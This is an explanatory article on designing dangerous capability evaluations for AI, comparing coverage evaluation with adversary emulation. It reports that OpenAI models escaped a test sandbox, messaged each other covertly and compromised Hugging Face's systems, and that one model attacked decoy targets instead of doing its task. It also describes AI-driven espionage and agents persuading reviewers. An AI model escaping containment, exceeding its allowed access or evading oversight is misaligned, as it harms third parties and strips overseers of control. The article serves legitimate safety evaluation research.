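# Exhaustive coverage and adversary emulation in dangerous capability evaluation

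## What are the two ways to design a dangerous capability evaluation?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run most of these tests before they release a model. The tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research or act without supervision. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access).

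*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general account of dangerous capability evaluations. It focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do harm. A perfectly obedient model with expert knowledge of virology is still dangerous if a terrorist is giving it orders. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its developer's systems and keep itself running elsewhere.

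*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an attacker along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this from actual harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the output. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's means to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a lone student has few, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

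In a *coverage evaluation*, evaluators try to list all the ways a model could cause or enable harm and test each one. In *adversary emulation*, they take on the goals, skills, budget and access of one realistic attacker and try to do what that attacker would do.

### The four steps

Both designs follow the same workflow, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out for models that already exist:

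1. Evaluators identify the routes by which the model could cause harm.
2. They design proxy tasks, safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.
3. They try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If the model can do them, the developer acts: it holds back the release, for instance, or stops training until it has dealt with the risk.

Step 1 produces a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what resources, by which steps and with what result. Step 2 requires a proxy because evaluators can't test for bioweapon capability by making a bioweapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one widely used proxy, a set of 322 questions that virologists wrote about things going wrong in a virology laboratory.

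Step 3 is harder than it sounds because evaluators have to get the model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. They do this through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Some tests are automatic. In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps them. Other tests compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without, and the difference in their results is the model's uplift. Uplift depends heavily on the task. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory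 trial with 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

For step 4, many developers set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which a developer's own policies require stronger protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two. A model that reached "High" needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting these rules, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Test results can also serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

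### One company network, tested both ways

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone break into a company and steal its customer records. The company has a few hundred staff, a mail server, a central server that controls everyone's accounts, and a database that holds the records.

A coverage team starts by listing failure modes, the distinct ways in which the model could cause or enable harm. To organize the list, it might borrow the Cyber Kill Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Zhang gives its seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation (using a flaw to run it), installation, command and control, and action on the attacker's objectives. The team enters every technique it knows of under each stage, then looks for harms the scheme leaves out. Shevlane and colleagues mention a good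 candidate, which is that a model working as a coding assistant could slip subtle bugs into the company's own software for someone to exploit later. Each failure mode gets its own proxy task. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, a puzzle in which the solver proves a successful hack by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

At the end the team has a table of separate abilities. The model might be able to map a network and collect passwords, for example, but not write a working exploit for a hardened server. The team still doesn't know how the model would fare against the whole network at once. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a model built for programming, which covered exploit writing, gaining higher privileges on a machine, mapping services and harvesting credentials. It calls these tests partial proxies that do not measure performance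 in a full corporate environment, with its identity systems and security controls.

An emulation team starts by choosing an attacker to imitate. Magic, an AI company whose policy Zhang quotes, describes one in unusual detail, as a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and a million dollars of computing. The team limits itself to that attacker's means. It builds a copy of the target company's network, switches on the defences, and tries to get the customer records with the model's help.

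Such a team takes whatever route looks easiest. If a reused password opens the mail server in the first hour, the team has no reason to find out whether the model can write exploits, and that box in the coverage team's table stays empty. But the exercise does answer the developer's actual question for this attacker, by showing whether the team got the records, how many days it spent, and where the model contributed. A second team working without the model would show how much of that was uplift. The result is a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service could do, and it has no bearing on the bugs in the company's software.

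### Where the designs come from

The coverage design is modeled on hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for the causes of accidents before they happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the traditional approach as decomposition. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into components, work out how each could fail, and combine the results into a figure for the whole system. Other methods, such as fault trees, trace chains of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. The engineer looks for a barrier to put between one event and the next.

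Decomposition works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, but often they do not. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the leg sensors produced a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software registered it as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed. Leveson and Thomas offer their own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for finding such interactions. AI evaluators who test one skill at a time face the same problem. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities.

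Adversary emulation comes from computer security. In June 2014 the Bank of England (2014) launched CBEST, a scheme for testing British financial firms. Testers use intelligence from government and commercial providers to identify who is likely to attack a particular firm, then copy those attackers' techniques to see how far they would get. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide to the scheme, splits the work between two outside companies. One writes evidence-based profiles of plausible attackers and turns them into scenarios, and the other carries out the scenarios. Only a small control group inside the firm knows that the attack is a test. Regulators elsewhere have since set up similar schemes, called threat-led penetration testing.

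MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, applied the idea to individual hacking groups. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers have used. Korban, Miller and colleagues (2017) drew on that catalogue and published threat reports to write *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan*, a script for behaving like APT3, a China-based group that steals documents and industrial secrets. The plan's three phases are getting in, spreading through the network while gaining privileges, and collecting and removing the data. Where the public record had gaps, the plan uses best guesses, marked in italics. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* advises testers to behave generally like the group, with some latitude in how they do it.

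AI models can now play these roles themselves. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the documented habits of five known hacking groups and set it against AI defenders on two simulated networks, one corporate and one military. The attackers compromised the corporate network in all ten runs. On the military network, the defenders stopped them or held them to a stalemate in all ten, whichever group they were imitating.

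Both traditions change when they are applied to AI. A bank that runs CBEST uses an attacker to test its own defences, whereas an AI evaluation uses a network to test the attacker's tool, the AI model. Hazard analysis changes in a stranger way, because a "failure mode" of an AI model may be the model competently doing exactly what its user wanted.

### Why success proves more than failure

A model that breaks into the test network once by its own skill is able to break into that network, even if it fails on every later attempt. If it never gets in, the evaluators know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and computing time they gave it. Somebody else may give it better prompts and tools or more computing time.

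Let *E* be the set of all methods by which anyone could prompt, equip or further train the model, and let *s*(*e*) be the model's true success rate at a task under method *e*. The model's ability at the task is the highest value of *s*(*e*) in *E*. Evaluators try only a subset *T* of these methods, and the highest value in *T* can never exceed the highest value in *E*. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on ability, but it gives an upper bound only if the evaluators have some further reason to think that *T* contains a method close to the best.

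The gap can be very wide. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo performed on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. At first the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt and all of them with several.

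Successes also need careful interpretation. A model may have seen the answers in training, which is why *FUSE* requires records of where test questions came from before a score is read as a capability. Success on a proxy task also sets a lower bound only on the model's ability at that task. Solving a puzzle about passwords does not prove that the model can break into a company's network. The most convincing successes are on tasks closest to the real one, and one accidental success showed that some models can break into company networks. In July 2026, CSIS recounts, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation found a way out of their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

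Problems arise when a developer treats a model's failure on an evaluation as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart find that the ordinary workflow relies on this inference, mostly without stating it: the model could not do the proxy tasks, so it is probably not dangerous, so the developer may release it. They list three conditions for the inference to hold. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, they must have elicited the model's abilities adequately, and success at the proxy must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. The last condition is easy to miss because an evaluation used as an alarm needs the converse, that success at the proxy is roughly *sufficient* for success at the dangerous task. If the proxy is writing a new exploit, but an attacker could get in with a stolen password, a model that fails the test might still be able to carry out the attack.

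Coverage evaluation tests every route to serious harm, and is meant to support the broad claim that the model cannot cause such harm by any of them. Adversary emulation narrows the claim to one that testing can support, that a particular attacker could not cause the harm with the model. In both designs, a failure counts as evidence only if further conditions hold, and these differ between the two.

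### Mixed in practice

Coverage evaluation and adversary emulation are ideal types. Few evaluators describe their own work as one or the other, and most published advice recommends some of each. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluations to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, and also want researchers to deliberately search for cases where the model does something alarming. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends covering the whole attack chain and also using multi-step scenarios that mirror what real attackers do. MITRE's ATT&CK can be used for both approaches, as a checklist of techniques and as a source of attacker profiles to imitate.

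Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading developers, divides evaluations slightly differently, into bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back. Like a coverage evaluation, it tests skills one by one, but it doesn't try to cover a full list. A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack from end to end, which is close to adversary emulation. The Forum adds that the line between the two types is not always precise.

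Even a team that wants pure coverage has to make assumptions about the attacker. It must decide whether the model gets five attempts at each task or a hundred, and the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker can spend. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that only some describe their attackers closely. Others use only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some, including those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no attacker.

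## How do evaluators try to cover every failure mode?

A coverage evaluation can test only the failure modes that somebody has thought of, so evaluators must first write a good list of them. Most leading developers seem to do this through discussion. For *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and found mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

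More methodical ways of building the list differ mainly in where they start. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harms people want to prevent, aspect-oriented hazard analysis from the properties of the AI system, and attack-chain grids from records of past attacks.

### Starting from the harm

STPA, the method of Leveson and Thomas, has four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that produces a loss if the surroundings are bad enough.
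2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI model.
3. They take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities. Nobody gives the command when it is needed, somebody gives it and the command itself does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
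4. They work out why each of these things might happen. The answers are called loss scenarios.

A developer might worry that its model will help someone steal a company's customer records. The theft is the loss, and one hazard is that the model gives working attack advice to a person who has no right to be on the network. Suspending a suspicious account is one command that should prevent this, and it yields four entries. The developer might never suspend the thief. It might suspend the company's own security tester, who was about to find the vulnerability. It might suspend the thief an hour after the records have been stolen, or lift the suspension the next day and let the thief continue.

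The analysts then look for causes. A suspension might come late because the thief spread the work over six accounts and the monitoring software scores each account separately. It might also come late because the employee on duty saw the problem but had no authority to cut off a paying customer. A search for faulty parts would miss both causes because nothing has broken.

Mylius tried the method on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out its code. The causes found include a security team that delays a shutdown under pressure to finish the research, and a human reviewer persuaded by the agent to approve its work.

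STPA requires a threat model and detailed knowledge of the system and the people who run it. It produces a list of unsafe commands and their causes, each traceable to a particular loss. Many of these entries don't depend on what the model can do, so a capability test wouldn't settle them, but some do call for one. For example, if a safeguard works only as long as the model can't persuade a reviewer, evaluators have a reason to test persuasion, which they could easily leave off a list of hacking techniques.

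Mylius is fairly modest about completeness. The four questions break a large search into small ones, which makes an unsafe command easier to spot, but other systematic methods might find the same problems. Mylius's stronger claim is that nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk without a systematic method. This implies that a systematic method is necessary for high assurance, not that any method is sufficient. The four questions thoroughly cover the commands in the diagram, but not any that the analysts forgot to draw.

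### Starting from the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start instead with the AI system's "aspects", which they sort into four categories. *Capabilities* are things the system can do, such as planning. *Domain knowledge* is the information it has, for example about viruses or software flaws. *Affordances* are the inputs, tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. *Impact domains* are the parts of the world that could be harmed, such as people's privacy or the power supply.

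Assessors divide each category into groups, then into single aspects, clusters of hazards, and individual hazards. To fill the lower levels, they draw on existing catalogues and incident databases, consult experts, and have people sort through suggestions from language models. For instance, the phishing entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue might prompt them to add AI-written phishing messages tailored to one victim, which they would file under knowledge of psychology.

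Assessors then put each aspect through three exercises. In the first, which Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In the company example, the aspect might be access to a live network. The model knows no more than before, but it can now run commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. In the second exercise, assessors look for harms that could come from what the system does well and from what it does badly. A model that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule belongs in both categories. In the third, they take aspects two at a time and look for risks that neither creates alone.

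Assessors start with whatever they can learn about the system, including its specifications, test results and expert opinion. They produce a set of risk scenarios, each with a broad band for its likelihood and severity, and a workbook combines these into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. They aim for a comprehensive structure in the top three levels of the tree and treat the entries they provide in the bottom two as examples that assessors must add to. They also accept less depth in exchange for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The tree gives assessors a place to record almost any hazard they think of and prompts them to look in places they might have skipped, but they still have to think of the hazards themselves.

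### Starting from past attacks

Cybersecurity has a long record of real attacks, which most other areas of AI risk lack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this record to build a list. It starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. The attempts include researching known software flaws, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, and picking out the sensitive documents in a large store of data.

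The evaluators condensed these records and other attack databases into seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working) and interception of other people's communications. They chose attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to become easier with AI. Combining the seven chains with the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain gives a grid of up to 49 cells.

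Rodriguez and colleagues focus on bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise, rather than trying to test every cell equally. They identified these stages by analysing detailed timelines of real breaches and asking experts to estimate how demanding each phase of historical attacks was relative to the others. A model that does months of expert work in a day could let many more people carry out an attack, while one that speeds up an already easy stage changes little.

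The resulting benchmark has 50 challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs, which has kept them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The framework is meant to produce a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much cheaper a model makes each kind of attack. Rodriguez and colleagues believe theirs is "the most comprehensive AI cyber risk evaluation framework published to date", but a framework could be more comprehensive than the others and still have large gaps. Theirs covers the stages of an attack systematically but is deliberately selective about everything else.

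### From a list to a test suite

These lists still have to be turned into tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps involved, using the example of an official who must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure.

The official first settles what the decision covers, such as one state over the next year. That shortens the list, because a state with no nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The threat model then shortens it further. If the worry is about insiders, researching the target from outside drops off the list, since an insider already knows the place. Evaluators then pick the abilities that would help such a person most. Gekker and colleagues choose lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to others. Evaluators set a threshold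 before they run any tests. In the example, the threshold is code that succeeds 10% of the time at moving across the network and doing damage, such as wiping a server.

Even a single ability needs many tests, because a model's success can depend on the programming language, the style of the code, or irrelevant text in the file. One failure is therefore weak evidence about the ability as a whole. Gekker and colleagues want a suite to vary these details and include overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky result. They also warn against counting a test toward an ability it doesn't really measure. For example, developers have often used challenges from a student hacking contest called CSAW, but some mostly test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze.

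The number of possible tests grows very quickly. Suppose evaluators describe each attack by five attributes: the attacker's skill, the way in, the type of system under attack, the tools the model has, and the attacker's aim. If each attribute has ten possible values, the number of distinct cases is

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁵ = 100,000.

At one working day per test, an engineer would need about 400 years to build a realistic test for each of the 100,000 cases. Adding a sixth attribute with ten values would raise the number of cases to a million.

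Software testers typically reduce the number of cases with a standard method called pairwise testing. They choose cases so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 1,000 combinations to cover. Each test case covers ten of them, so the evaluators need at least 100 cases. A known construction covers all 1,000 with 121 cases, compared with the 100,000 needed to test all five attributes in every combination.

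This smaller set of tests can miss harms that need three attributes at once. There are ten ways to choose three attributes out of five, and each has 1,000 combinations of values, for a total of 10,000. The 121 cases contain at most 1,210 of them, so nearly nine in ten three-way combinations go untested. Wisakanto and colleagues' method has the same problem. It examines aspects in pairs, and for larger combinations it relies on cataloguing threats that people already know or can imagine. Yet their own example of a dangerous combination has three parts: strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. A model with all three might plan attacks that it could not plan with any two.

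Evaluators can discard most of the 100,000 cases as absurd or nearly identical, but they must judge which attacks are plausible. They can also test a random sample and put a statistical bound on the rest, but the sample represents only the cases on the list. Gekker and colleagues conclude that a suite containing every meaningfully different vulnerability is impractical, even for testing the single skill of finding vulnerabilities in software. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They suggest that estimates of total risk from an incomplete set may be lower bounds.

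### Where lists fail

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took a route that would have been hard to list in advance. According to OpenAI (2026), the OpenAI models involved were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they could exploit software flaws, in an environment without direct internet access. The environment did include Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised it and caused an outage. They reached Hugging Face through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same program.

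A grid of attacks on customers' networks omits attacks by a model on its evaluators' own equipment. STPA might have done better, since an analyst who treated the evaluation itself as a system to control would have asked how the isolation could fail. But the analyst's diagram would probably have shown Artifactory delivering packages and omitted messages between agents.

Some evaluators at least say what their lists leave out. *FUSE*, which appeared two months after the break-in, states that it does not cover long-running autonomous action, coordination between agents, or anything in the physical world. Readers therefore know not to take its results as reassurance about agents that work together.

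A list can also contain every step of an attack and still miss what makes the attack dangerous. The best evidence for this comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who studied misuse of Anthropic's Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to the techniques in ATT&CK. It also gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage.

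All 13,873 recorded actions fitted a technique in the catalogue, but the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. The highest-scoring case, with the maximum score of 100, was an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in November 2025. The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it could carry out much of the operation by itself. The campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts.

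The difference was in how the attackers combined the techniques. Claude carried out a step, looked at the result and decided what to do next, with people intervening at only a few points. ATT&CK has no entry for chaining techniques this way, for an AI system's decisions about what to do next, or for execution without a human. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, concludes that the catalogue does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers so dangerous. The company says it is discussing changes with MITRE.

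The risk scores warrant some caution because Anthropic designed them itself, and the study includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. But the catalogue's lack of an entry on autonomous orchestration doesn't depend on the scores, and anyone can check it.

The gap exists because ATT&CK records what human attackers have done, and humans decide on the next step as a matter of course, so nobody would have thought to list that as a technique. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that such frameworks assume human-driven threats with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems as attackers in their own right. Evaluators outside cybersecurity lack even this starting point, as far as Jackson and colleagues are aware. They know of no equivalent catalogue for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, or loss of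 control over AI systems.

Records of past behaviour can also lead evaluators to underrate techniques that are rare but used by high-risk attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues weight techniques partly by how often attackers use them. In Anthropic's data, only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for lateral movement, so it would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by frequency. Yet those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high-risk attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues also consider severity when they choose their attack chains, which should partly correct for this.

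### Adding a line after an incident

When a failure mode missing from the list causes an incident, evaluators can at least add it. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, some of which may be impossible. The testers put decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure and watched whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already in use, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

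This is an alignment evaluation, unlike most items on a coverage list, because it measures what a model is inclined to do when it gets stuck. Both models were told to develop exploits and ran without the safeguards that would normally block them, so the 56% does not estimate how often Sol misbehaves in ordinary use.

Astra's zero is harder to interpret because the test and the model's training were partly responses to the same event. After the incident, OpenAI strengthened the training so that Astra would respect security restrictions more reliably. A good result could show that the model has learned to respect restrictions in general, or only in situations that resemble this one. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify how the decoy test relates to the incident and to Astra's training. It also added that an absence of observed failures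 does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

When evaluators add to a list after each incident, the new entry guards well against a repeat of that incident, but the next surprise may look quite different. The Hugging Face case suggests that evaluators could sometimes add entries sooner, because agents were passing messages through Artifactory about two months before any of them used it to get out.

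### The case for a list anyway

Defenders of structured methods claim only that these methods find more failure modes than unstructured group discussion does, and there is some evidence for this.

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case, and found several causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. This is weak evidence for STPA, since the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and a second look by any method might have found more. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They identified defects, and finding these at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, the systems were not frontier AI models, the claim about preventing incidents was made in hindsight, and one of the two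 people who wrote up the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

The attack-chain grid has also exposed a gap in testing. Rodriguez and colleagues compared existing AI evaluations with the stages of an attack and found that evaluators had focused mostly on exploiting vulnerabilities. Evaluators had given much less attention to reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and keeping a foothold in a network, although models showed significant potential in all three. People across the field had been building cyber tests for years without correcting this imbalance. A grid makes such gaps hard to overlook, though a group of experts might well have noticed this one without it.

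Another argument for a structured list doesn't depend on the number of hazards found. Outsiders can see what the evaluators considered and challenge a particular omission. When the system changes, the evaluators can trace which entries the change affects without restarting the discussion. Workshop minutes are much less useful for either purpose.

Critics reply that all this is slow, expensive and dependent on the analyst's judgement, and that it may draw attention away from the few risks that matter most. Mylius partly agrees, and advises companies that already know which hazards worry them most to work on preventing those before attempting full coverage. STPA can also be limited to the commands relevant to a single loss.

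A direct comparison on a real AI system would settle the matter, and Mylius proposes one that a company could run cheaply. One or two employees would apply STPA to a single threat model, record their hours, and compare the hazards they found with those the company's existing methods had identified.

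## What does a clean result from a coverage evaluation prove?

Suppose a coverage team has worked through its whole list and the model has done nothing dangerous. The team would like to claim that none of the listed failure modes is present, and the developer would like to claim that the model cannot cause serious harm at all. The developer's claim depends on Barnett and Thiergart's three premises: a complete list of threats, valid proxy tasks and full elicitation. The team's narrower claim still depends on the last two.

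Whether these premises are defensible depends on who would do the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think a defence may be possible for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to find every route that malicious people could find, which is hardest when the attacker is a state. But evaluators have an advantage in elicitation, because they can test a helpful-only model and train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service.

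The premises are much harder to defend for a model acting on its own. It might find a route that no human has thought of, or succeed without the skill that the proxy measures. Evaluators would also have to elicit nearly all of the model's capability, since there is no human attacker whose means they could match. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify valid proxies or full elicitation in this case. They want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its premises. They also think developers can't yet justify many of them, so this rule would stop a lot of current work.

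Statistical methods can't establish these premises, but they can estimate how often a model with a clean record might still do the harmful thing if future inputs resemble the tests.

### Zero failures in *n* tests

In this kind of calculation, a "failure" is a test in which the model does the harmful thing, such as giving working attack advice. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of all the inputs that testers might draw, and they draw *n* of them independently. It passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of a clean run is

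(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean run would be a fluke. The usual convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes several applications, including how doctors use the rule to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. Evaluators can also choose a different confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to AI control systems and finds that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

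After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model ten million times with inputs from the same distribution as the tests, the result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
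| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model failing on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

The 3/*n* limit is often too low because real tests are seldom independent. Benchmarks tend to contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within a family, the evaluator divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 10,000 tests are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to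 roughly 0.1%.

The limit also applies to the whole mixture of tests, not to each failure mode on the list. If a team spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 100 failure modes, each gets 100 tests, and the limit for any one of them is about 3%. With a fixed number of tests, a longer list therefore gives weaker evidence about each failure mode.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

An evaluation usually comes out clean only after testers have found failures and the developer has fixed them. The remaining worry is that there may be kinds of failure nobody has found yet.

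Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how much of a rainforest's insect life their traps have missed. A common solution is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If testers have run *n* tests and seen *f*₁ kinds of failure exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about

*f*₁/*n*.

We can see why by picking one of the *n* tests at random and treating it as the next one. It shows a kind of failure absent from the others only if that kind appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a test is *f*₁/*n*. If testers have seen 14 kinds of failure once each in 2,000 tests, the estimate is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. At that rate, about 70,000 of ten million similar uses would produce a kind of failure that the tests never revealed.

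*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the insect's species. In tests on six security-critical programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had reasonably little bias.

The formula needs an adjustment when testers have found no failures, because *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) solves this by counting every distinct behaviour of the program, harmless or not. An input that exposed a bug would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a bug.

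*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to the decision to release software. It treats each problem a beta tester encounters as a random draw from the problems users in general would encounter. The number of defects that turned up exactly once, divided by the number of encounters, is then an upper bound on the probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect. Developers can compute this bound without knowing how many defects there are or how common each one is.

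This "upper bound" holds only on average. In one simulation, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas drew samples of 25 encounters from a program with 20 equally common bugs. The bound averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but it was at or above the truth in only 53% of individual samples, and a developer with one small beta test has only one sample. With 100 encounters per sample, the bound was at or above the truth 89% of the time.

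The bound also requires records of how many users encountered each defect, which public bug archives don't provide because people rarely report a bug that is already on file. It counts a crash and a cosmetic glitch equally. It applies only to the software as tested, so a developer who retrains an AI model to fix the failures would need to collect a new sample.

All these estimates depend on what counts as a "kind". An evaluator who files every leaked password, key and address under "privacy" will have fewer kinds seen only once than one who separates them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the Good–Turing estimate to machine learning, shows that merging categories can only make the untested share look smaller. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a sensible definition for developers, which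 is to treat a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

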